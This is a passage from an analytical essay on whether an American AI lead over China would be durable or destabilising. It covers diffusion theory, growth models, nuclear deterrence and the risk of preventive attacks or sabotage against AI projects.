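Japan is the most useful case because its firms dominated the industries that experts then thought decisive. But other factors could also explain the outcomes that Ding attributes to the spread of technology. Japan had half the population of the United States and went through a banking crisis in the 1990s. The United States of 1900 had more land, coal and people than Germany. With only three cases, Ding cannot fully separate the effects of these factors from those of the spread of technology.

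Ding's theory could favor either the United States or China. He has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that the United States has many more universities able to train AI engineers. China's factories and American policy may since have weakened that argument. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

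The events of 2025 and 2026 give Ding's argument some support. Chinese labs kept copying or matching American advances within months, at much lower cost, and published many of the results for anyone to use. If a government can download a model nearly as good as the best one, how well its companies use it could easily matter more than a few months' difference in quality. But nobody yet knows whether AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies. After the first power stations opened in 1882, American factories took about 40 years to reorganize around electric motors. An AI agent can rewrite a company's software and train its staff, which might remove some of the bottlenecks that gave countries with more engineers an advantage.

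### How a short lead could grow by itself

Ding's cases involve technologies, such as the steam engine, that could not help design their successors. AI models can, and Qi thinks this changes the competition. Chinese labs used to benefit when American models improved, because they could train their own systems on the outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused teams linked to three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. American companies are now blocking this practice while using their best models in their own research, so less knowledge reaches Chinese labs and more goes into improving American models. Qi adds that there is not yet enough evidence that the two countries' rates of improvement have permanently diverged.

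Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Suppose AI makes growth accelerate, so that an economy doubles in eight years, then in four, two and one. A rival follows the same path a year behind. At first the leader is only 9 percent richer, but after four doublings it is twice as rich. With steady growth, the leader would have stayed 9 percent ahead.

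Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when a lead of this kind fades and when it grows. In the simplest version, two things shrink the leader's advantage. The follower copies the technology, at a rate F, and catches up in using it, at a rate S. Two others enlarge it. Wider use generates data that improve the technology, with strength L, and better technology encourages wider use, with strength U. The gap grows if:

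L × U > F × S

If F and S are both 0.2 a year, the right side is 0.04. With L and U at 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the gap eventually halves about every seven years. With L and U at 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the gap eventually grows by about 10 percent a year. So a lead can last even if AI never improves itself, as long as the leader uses AI widely enough to keep learning. If AI research speeds itself up enough to outpace copying, F becomes negative and the gap grows whatever the value of S.

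A country cannot use more AI than its hardware can run. In Sytsma's model, a shortage of chips therefore slows the leader down, but the leader can still widen its lead by spending its extra income on more hardware.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in only about a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower after 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment adjusted. Sytsma acknowledges that these shares are not forecasts. The technology gap was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of the 100-fold cases, and Sytsma chose a range for that setting that made the gap self-reinforcing by assumption in about five in eight of all simulations. Sytsma also assumed that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it.

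Sytsma found that the follower was about as likely to catch up after a two-year head start as after a three-month one, although longer head starts made the gap more extreme when it did grow. Washington could therefore gain a lasting advantage from a short lead or lose a long one, depending on how fast the technology leaks and how widely American companies use it. This supports Ding's emphasis on use, even though Sytsma reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about lasting leads.

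Recent evidence for a self-reinforcing lead comes mostly from inside the AI companies. Besides METR's estimate, *The Epoch Brief* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index, though one model is weak evidence. The gap with China gives less support. Even a nine-month gap is well within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. A self-reinforcing lead should keep widening over several generations of models, but the gap has gone up and down.

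Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, want strategists to plan for several possible futures, because nobody knows whether rivals can keep copying breakthroughs quickly. For the next few years, Ding's argument is probably the better guide to national income, since most companies change slowly. The argument for a self-reinforcing lead is more convincing for AI research itself and for tasks, such as hacking, that need little besides good models and computing power.

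### When a challenger reaches parity

A simple formula shows how much a change in growth would matter for parity, the zone between 80 and 120 percent of the leader's power:

years = ln(target ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ difference in growth rates

Suppose a challenger has 75 percent of the leader's power, and its power grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the leader's. It reaches 80 percent of the leader's power in ln(0.80 ÷ 0.75) ÷ 0.02, or about 3 years, and then takes about 20 more years to pass 120 percent.

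| Effect of AI on growth | Result for a challenger that starts at 75 percent |
|---|---|
| None, so the challenger still grows 2 points faster | Enters the parity zone in about 3 years and stays about 20 |
| The leader now grows 3 points faster, permanently | Falls to 50 percent in about 14 years |
| Both gain 3.8 points, the challenger three years later | Falls to 71 percent, then enters the zone after about 9 years |

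The middle row requires a lasting change of 5 points in relative growth, which is more than RAND's estimate of the entire gain from AI agents. The leader would have to gain that much while the challenger gained nothing. The last row is closer to Ding's view of how technology spreads. In that row, a three-year head start delays parity by about six years but doesn't prevent it, and a nine-month head start would delay it by less than a year and a half.

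Forecasts over longer periods depend as much on births and immigration as on AI. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Transition*, simulated the world economy to 2100. With the United Nations' 2017 population projections, China ended with 25.6 percent of world output and the United States with 11.2 percent. With the 2024 projections, which assume fewer Chinese births, the shares were 14.9 and 14.4 percent. Ending immigration cut the American share from 14.4 to 9.2 percent. Adding a very rapid shift to automation instead gave the United States 25.3 percent and China 16.9 percent. But the model assumes that the United States keeps a technological edge all century, so the results are not evidence that AI would create one.

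The starting point is just as uncertain. At market exchange rates, China's economy in 2025 was a little under two-thirds the size of America's. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China, it was about a third larger. Depending on the measure, China has either not yet entered the parity zone or has already passed through it without a war.

Comparisons at market exchange rates can mislead even about the direction of change. On that measure, China's output reached about 75 percent of the American level in 2021, and the ratio has since fallen by more than 10 percentage points, although China's real output grew faster over the period. Higher inflation in the United States, falling prices in China and a weaker yuan outweighed the faster growth. The fall in the ratio therefore does not show that China lost military strength.

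Purchasing power parity is better for comparing what governments can buy at home, such as soldiers' labor, ships and concrete, while market exchange rates are better for comparing what they have to buy abroad, including oil and foreign chips.

The choice of measure can even reverse the predicted effect of an AI boom. Suppose the United States begins to grow 3 percentage points a year faster than China. At market exchange rates, China moves further below the parity zone, but at purchasing power parity it starts at about 133 percent of the American level, enters the zone in about three and a half years and stays there for more than 13. Taken literally, the 80 to 120 percent rule would then imply that American success in AI raises the risk of war for more than a decade. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates for when the danger begins or ends.

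### Why the theories disagree about stopping a rise

Suppose AI does what its American advocates hope, and a challenger that was about to reach parity instead falls to 50 percent of the leader's power. Power transition theorists would expect less danger, because the challenger could no longer hope to overturn the leader's rules by force, however much it resented them.

Copeland and Beckley think a state becomes dangerous when it falls behind or stalls, so they would expect a greater risk of conflict. A government that expects to fall from 75 percent to 50 may decide that now is its best chance to take disputed territory or win concessions. The two kinds of theory disagree mainly about the years of decline. Both allow for peace once the challenger has fallen far behind and accepted its position.

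China's relative decline would be more dangerous if it happened quickly. If a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two countries' combined power, falling from 75 to 50 percent of the leader's strength lowers that chance from 43 to 33 percent. Spread over 14 years, the loss is less than one percentage point a year, which in Powell's model would lead to an attack only if war destroyed almost nothing. Copeland would reply that leaders look much further ahead than a year. Even so, slower economic growth alone gives China little reason to strike in any particular year. A sudden American advantage in cyberattack or in finding hidden weapons could change China's chances within months, long before AI had much effect on either country's GDP.

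## What nuclear weapons leave of an AI lead

Most of what scholars know about rising and declining great powers comes from before 1945. About 88 percent of the great-power years that Monteiro counted fall before the nuclear age, and so do all the wars in Organski and Kugler's table. Of Allison's 16 cases, 14 predate nuclear weapons, and 12 of those ended in war. The two cases from the nuclear age, the Cold War and the reunification of Germany, stayed peaceful. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since the reunified Germany was an ally of Britain and France and had no nuclear weapons of its own.

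All the theories of war, and the coercive version of hegemonic stability theory, assume that a much stronger state can defeat a weaker one or force it to obey. Either is hard to do to a state with a *secure second strike*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survived it.

### Whether the bomb made transitions safe

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler looked at crises since 1945 and found that nuclear weapons gave their owners no reliable advantage over states without them. China, for example, sent troops against the Americans in Korea in 1950, 14 years before it tested its first nuclear bomb. Organski and Kugler expected a dissatisfied challenger near parity to be dangerous whatever weapons the two sides had. Kugler and the political scientist Frank Zagare later argued that mutual deterrence is fragile at parity if the challenger is willing to take risks.

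Robert Jervis argued the opposite in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Once each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, neither can win in any useful sense, so being somewhat ahead matters little. Waltz agreed, and thought a small number of well-hidden weapons was enough.

The Cold War does not settle the argument, because the likely explanation for the peace depends on how power is measured. The American lead could explain it if the measure is GDP, but nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation if the measure is the composite index. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999. All four countries had nuclear weapons, and both conflicts stopped far short of all-out war. This fits Jervis better than Organski, though there are few cases. Nuclear weapons probably make a large war much less likely,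 but they do not remove the small disputes that, according to Kim and Morrow, grow into large wars.

### Why getting AGI first might not be enough

Fearon, who explained the commitment problem in 1995, applied Jervis's kind of reasoning to AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution," a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" broadly, for anything from current models to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities).

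Following Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary both because they are so destructive and because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Its economy is tiny, so it has very little power by the power transition formula. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a great power's protection against a determined attacker, but its nuclear forces now make an invasion too dangerous. North Korea has kept building warheads even though the United States has thousands more.

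Nuclear weapons surely add to North Korea's safety today, but they can't account for all of it. The country survived for more than 50 years after the Korean War before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a defense treaty with China, and its artillery could hit Seoul.

Fearon compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose Washington would accept a 2 percent risk of nuclear war over some island and Beijing would accept 5 percent. Beijing can outbid Washington even if American forces in the area are twice as strong. Better conventional forces still help, because the side losing the conventional fight has to make the next, more dangerous bid. But AI that strengthened American forces would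 not make Washington care more about the island. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two policy researchers call this kind of contest a "balance of nerves" and point out that the United States is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but still cannot impose its will on it.

To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. If the target had 100 separately hidden weapons, and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance would rise to 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten risk of nuclear retaliation.

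The attacker also could not learn which of these figures was right. It could practice tracking submarines but could not rehearse the whole attack, which would involve thousands of steps and an enemy that reacts. AGI might produce better simulations, but Fearon argues that without real attacks to check the new forecasts against, nobody could easily tell whether they were more accurate or badly misleading.

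Meanwhile the defender could do a great deal, even without AGI of its own. It could "air-gap" the computers that control its weapons, which means cutting them off from outside networks, and protect radio orders with printed tables of random codes. Cheap decoys would multiply the number of targets. A commander could toss a coin to decide where to send a launcher, and no machine could know the destination before the toss. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that if the oceans became transparent, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could keep them in Lake Qinghai. (Lake Qinghai is only about 30 meters deep, so it may not be the best hiding place.)

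A hacker who did get into the command network would gain only time, because the weapons would still be there when the defender restored contact. The attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before then.

Missile defense has a different weakness, since nuclear weapons can arrive by other routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defenses. Fearon suggests that a worried state could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine did something similar with conventional weapons in June 2025, when it attacked Russian air bases with drones it had hidden deep inside Russia.

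Fearon concludes that getting AGI first would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and would give it only limited power to coerce one. He therefore sees little reason for an all-out race. He accepts that AI could still help a state seize or defend territory that matters less to its opponent, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. For instance, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, and he can suggest no defense against it.

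### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

Others are less confident that the weapons will stay hidden. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2025), a review of the RAND researcher Edward Geist's book of the same name, quotes several of them. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, warned in 2021 that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of vast amounts of data, could let states reliably detect mobile missiles and submarines. The political scientist James Johnson thinks AI could make the hunt for mobile weapons faster and cheaper, and let a state destroy them without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, a leader might find it easier to order such an attack.

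Better sensing could make truck-mounted missiles easier to find. If a truck drives at 30 kilometers an hour and a satellite photographs it every 30 minutes, it could be anywhere within about 700 square kilometers by the next picture. With a picture every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 20 square kilometers. AI could also spot the truck under camouflage, combine photographs with radar and intercepted signals, and learn where its crew usually goes. But a missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China, so the truck could drive away unless the missile received new directions in flight.

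Fearon treats a disarming strike and a perfect defense as alternatives, but a state could combine imperfect versions of both. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads. If a first strike destroys 95 percent of them and missile defenses stop 80 percent of the rest, about three get through. If the strike destroys 99 percent and the defenses stop 95 percent of the rest, the chance that even one gets through is only about one in seven. Moderate improvements in both could matter a great deal. Even so, the attacker would be risking its cities without being able to measure beforehand whether its strike would destroy 95 or 99 percent of the warheads, and neither the strike nor the defenses would stop bombs that the rival had already smuggled in.

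China has more reason than Russia to fear a disarming American strike because its arsenal is smaller. The Pentagon estimates that it grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. The United States would also need satellites, underwater sensors and interceptors for such an attack, and those take years to build. A lead of seven to nine months in AI models is short by comparison, unless AI speeds up factories as much as it speeds up research.

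Geist doubts that computers can ever provide the complete picture of the enemy's forces that a disarming strike would require. According to Lin, Geist has two independent reasons. One is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. Deciding which reports to ignore takes knowledge that the reports do not contain. In an interview carried by KBIA (2023), a Missouri radio station, Geist said that a state cannot make up for "knowledge you don't have just by buying a bigger computer".

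His other reason is that computing which situation the data describe can take too long. If 20 objects on a screen could each be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations. With 40 objects, there are about a trillion. More sensors rule out some combinations but also give the computer more information to fit together, and in the hardest cases the work grows faster than computing power can.

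This second argument is weaker than it appears. Lin, who admires the book, notes that the result applies only to the worst cases, which a commander might never face, and that an approximate answer often takes far less computing. An approximate answer could be enough to win a conventional battle. A disarming strike leaves less room for error because it fails if a single submarine escapes, and the defender can use decoys to make the attacker's problem as hard as possible.

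Most of Fearon's argument would hold even if Geist were wrong about computing. Fearon relies on Geist when he discusses combining data from many sensors, and he makes a similar claim about tracking large numbers of hypersonic missiles. But a computer that could solve all such problems instantly still could not predict the result of a future coin toss. Nobody could rehearse the attack, and a bomb in a shipping container would still bypass missile defenses.

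AI could also help the side that is hiding. Lin thinks the defender has the advantage here, because it knows its own weapons and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes some of the tricks Geist has in mind, including fake signals and objects designed to fool image-recognition systems. The techniques that might find a submarine are also among the best for thwarting the search. If American AI were far better than China's, though, the United States would have the better tools for both searching and hiding.

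A superintelligence might still disarm a nuclear state by a method that no one has thought of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people who speculate about whether it could do so to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon thinks that no policy could protect against an AGI that could do anything physics allows. He argues that racing to get such power first would make little sense either, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

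### When fear of a first strike is enough

A government may react to the possibility of a disarming strike long before anyone can carry one out. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Rendall and colleagues also warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

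Such a government would gain little by starting a nuclear war in calm times, since its rival would retaliate. It would have more reason to prepare to fire quickly. It could plan to launch as soon as its radars detected incoming missiles, give local commanders permission to fire if they lost contact with the capital, or let computers make part of the decision. These measures make a disarming strike harder but a false alarm more dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, but a system built to respond within minutes might leave no time for such a judgment.

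Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear-armed states to be less likely to use AI in ways that could speed up escalation if they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. Fearon's countermeasures can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on which ones a state chooses. More submarines would give its leaders time to think. Bombs hidden in foreign cities would be hard to control and could start the war they were meant to prevent if anyone found one. Fearon accepts that trying to restore deterrence could create new dangers, and he thinks a first strike is more likely to come from mutual fear in a crisis than from a deliberate plan.

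### Less dominance and less fear

If nuclear deterrence holds, an American lead in AI would achieve less than its advocates hope, but it would also give China less to fear. The United States could become richer, make better conventional weapons and set the terms on which others use its technology, but it could not dictate to China on matters for which Chinese leaders would risk nuclear war. China could fall far behind in AI and still be safe from conquest, which removes one of the main reasons for a declining state to attack.

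| China's nuclear deterrent | What the United States gains from its lead | What Chinese leaders fear |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, and Beijing is confident in it | Wealth, influence and an edge in limited conflicts | Losing rank and giving way on lesser matters |
| Secure, but Beijing doubts it | Little more | A disarming strike |
| Vulnerable | Leverage even over China's vital interests | Conquest or dictated terms |

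The middle row is the worst trade-off for Washington, which would face a frightened rival without gaining much extra power over it. The bottom row is closest to what Amodei hoped for in 2024 and would give Washington the most control. It also describes the most dangerous kind of lead to acquire, because Beijing would have strong reasons to prevent it while that was still possible.

The reassurance does not extend to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, which would still face the dangers that Monteiro described.

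All this gives Washington a reason to leave China's deterrent alone while competing in other areas. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and in January 2025 Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome. The shield may never work well against a large attack, but Chinese military planners have to consider how much AI might improve it.

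## Whether an AI lead would provoke an attack

Nuclear weapons protect China and the United States from conquest, but they may not deter smaller attacks. A government that feared its rival's AI could corrupt a training run, cut the power to a data center, assassinate researchers or fire missiles at a chip plant. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller counts all of these as *preventive attacks*, a broader category than preventive war. Any of them could lead to war if the victim retaliated.

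### Who would be most tempted to strike

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether the prospect of AGI could lead states to attack one another. According to Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, its framework has four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The fourth includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, even if it never invades.

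They expect the greatest danger when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change will be fast and the first country's advantage will last. These are roughly the conditions under which the commitment problem leads to war.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this comparison to preventive attacks in general.

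An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose either side would lose 20 by attacking, counting the likely retaliation. The state that is behind would lose 100 if its rival got AGI first, but it has to act before anyone knows whether the rival's project will work. If it thinks the project has a 40 percent chance of success and an attack has a 30 percent chance of stopping it, attacking would prevent an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.3 × 100, or 12. That is less than 20, so it doesn't attack. Now suppose the leader has AGI, knows that it works, and is 90 percent sure that its rival will soon have it too. The leader would lose only 60 if its monopoly ended, but its better hackers have a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival. Attacking would prevent an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 60, or 27, which is more than the 20 it would lose by attacking.

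If Burdette and Demelash are right, the state that leads in AI may be more dangerous than the state that is behind, although people who expect a lead to keep the peace usually assume the opposite. The more valuable the leader's monopoly, the more it has to lose when the monopoly ends, and its best chance to prevent that comes while it is still far ahead. An AI monopoly would therefore not be stable just because the state that held it was content with the world as it was.

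Nuclear history gives this some support. Israel, which most experts believe has the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East, destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025. The United States did not attack the Soviet program in the 1940s or the Chinese one in 1964. Iraq, Syria and Iran could do much less damage in return than the Soviet Union could have done in Europe. China could do far more today, which is a good reason to accept that the absolute risk is low.

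The finding also applies to a monopoly, which the United States does not have. China already has models nearly as good, and a lead of seven to nine months gives Washington less to preserve by force than a monopoly would.

### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence and argues that they make the race a bad idea. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. To do that, it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and improve military power too suddenly for other states to keep up. The second assumption is that governments are rational and understand this.

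If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They could not stop it once it succeeded, so they would have to act before then. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as the kind of statement that gives the two countries reason to worry.

An all-out attack on the United States would be as disastrous for China as an American superintelligence. But Katzke and Futerman think Beijing might gamble on a limited attack, using hackers, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited too. The attack would only have to destroy enough data centers or chip plants to remove the American lead. They suggest that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

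Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. A rival might not attack if it did not realize how important superintelligence was, if it did not know about the project, or if it thought it could win the race itself. A project that needed enormous data centers would be hard to hide. The third exception matters most for the value of a lead, because a rival that is only a few months behind still has some hope of winning, while one that is three years behind may have none. Anthropic's *2028* treats a close race as the destabilizing outcome and a lead of 12 to 24 months as the safe one, but Katzke and Futerman's reasoning implies that a longer lead could make a preventive attack more likely.

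They see two further dangers even if nobody attacks. A technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. And a government or company that kept control would gain so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a "trust dilemma". Each side would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and would race only because it expected the other to. If so, a reliable way to verify that neither was building it would be enough to stop the race. They think such verification is possible because inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary commercial AI. That is now doubtful, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their most advanced models largely to sell them.

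The argument works well against people who want to race because they think AI will be decisive, but less well against those who expect an American lead to bring useful but limited advantages, since a rival would have little reason to risk war over those. But they couldn't then expect the lead to make Beijing give up competing. Similarly, if nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, as Fearon argues, there is less reason either to race or to attack.

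### Reasons to hold back

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's program, and missile strikes on data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either government going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside.

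Rendall and colleagues add that this complacency is dangerous, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence will also underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Leaders can also change their minds. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. They think a government might take the same risk over AI, especially if it could see that its rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves.

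China may have particular reasons to wait. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, predicts that China will follow American AI closely, partly because American companies cannot keep their secrets from Chinese spies. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing could be content to let Americans reach AGI first, and then to steal or copy the results and put them to better use. A government with that plan would not want to destroy the laboratories it was learning from. It might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

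This last reason for restraint depends on China's ability to follow American advances. If American companies stop Chinese laboratories from learning from their models, as Anthropic recommends, the American lead would widen, but Beijing would have less reason to leave American AI alone and could find sabotage more attractive.

If beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do, as Mueller argues, then telling political leaders how powerful it may become could make them more willing to attack. Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy. Most of them would say that leaders should be informed anyway, but Clark considers that answer incomplete. People who argue for an American lead often tell the public that AI will decide everything. In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). If Chinese leaders believe this, they have more reason to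 fear falling behind.

The two sides may also misjudge the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues point out that outsiders can count missiles and aircraft much more easily than they can measure AI, and that a state may enter a crisis without knowing that hackers have already broken into its systems. Suppose China thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning a fight near its coast, while the United States, which has secretly disabled some Chinese radars, puts its own chance at 70 percent, so both expect to win. Washington could correct China's mistake only by revealing what it had done, which would let China repair the radars.

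### Taiwan

The most likely place for such a crisis is Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of Nvidia's best AI chips. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls American reliance on Taiwan "a glaring vulnerability" and recommends making more chips in the United States.

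A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, since export controls already keep many of the best chips out of China. If Chinese leaders found the American lead intolerable, they could blockade Taiwan to slow American progress without attacking American territory. But a blockade would not remove the lead, because the chips already in American data centers would keep working, and it would wreck much of China's foreign trade. AI is therefore more likely to add to Beijing's reasons for acting against Taiwan than to be the main one.

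Taiwan's chips also give Washington more reason to defend the island. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks of war, and the United States would bid higher for an island that supplied its AI industry. That could deter China, but it would also make a war more dangerous if deterrence failed. Moving chip production to America would reduce the danger to the industry, but it might lead Beijing to conclude that Washington would no longer fight for Taiwan.

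Mueller notes that AI could also become a target in a war that began for other reasons. If China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, either might attack the other's data centers to weaken it or to force it to make peace. In that case, an AI lead would have played no part in starting the war, but it would have given each side more targets on the other's home territory.

### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

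Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to attack one another's AI projects and want to use that expectation as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI company Scale. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. No state would make the attempt because every state would know this.

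Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so states would "act to disable threatening AI projects". They could start with covert operations to spoil training runs and escalate to physically destroying data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues combine this deterrence with two other policies, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive. A country could still try to lead, but not by so much that its rivals felt they had to act.

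In this account, unlike the one that advocates of an American lead offer, peace depends on each side being able to damage the other's AI program, and a decisive lead would be a reason to attack.

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, raised several objections with two colleagues. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, evaluated the proposal, and Mazarr's later essay restates their main criticisms:

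- Neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.
- No clear threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and spies could not report reliably enough on a rival's progress to justify a war.
- A state that got to superintelligence before the attack came could use it to block the attack, so the threat gives each side a reason to hurry.
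- Each side would watch the other so nervously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The lack of a clear threshold is the hardest of these problems to fix. Suppose each side checks every month whether the other is about to pull decisively ahead, and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. Over five years, or 60 checks, each side has a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The chance that at least one of the two sides has one is 70 percent.

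The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker, because sabotage need not involve missiles. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran soon replaced them. Sabotage that delayed American companies by three months would still leave them ahead of China, so Beijing would have to repeat it, and the risk of discovery would grow each time. The side that is behind in AI is also likely to be behind in hacking, so an American lead would make it easier for Washington to sabotage China's program than for Beijing to sabotage America's. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about who is more likely to attack.

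Mazarr also argues that MAIM misunderstands the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and above all make their societies and data centers harder to damage.

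This alternative depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual. METR's evidence that progress has sped up counts somewhat against the forecast, though progress can speed up without a sudden jump. If a sudden jump did come, promises not to attack would be least reliable at the time each side most needed them.

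### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the long wait for AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. During the wait, governments cannot tell what their rivals have built or plan to do with it, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open path to AGI would shorten this period of uncertainty.

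Kreps also expects AGI itself to make rivals less likely to blunder into a war that neither side wants. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and rivals that used similar methods might reach similar forecasts.

Kreps's argument assumes that governments can see one another's test results, scale of training and other signs of progress, and that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret, and that China might prefer secrecy. In practice, racing tends to reduce openness, as shown by American efforts to stop Chinese laboratories from copying models.

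Better information can correct mistakes about who would win, but a state that correctly foresees its own decline still has a reason to attack. If China accurately forecast that it would lose most of its bargaining power by 2029, it might be more willing to act in 2027, and faster AI progress would strengthen that reason.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that the speed of AI development is itself the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies that compete this fiercely cut corners on safety and security, and governments have little time to understand what their rivals are doing. Kreps is probably right that secrecy is dangerous, but that is a reason for openness whether development is fast or slow.

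### What games and simulations add

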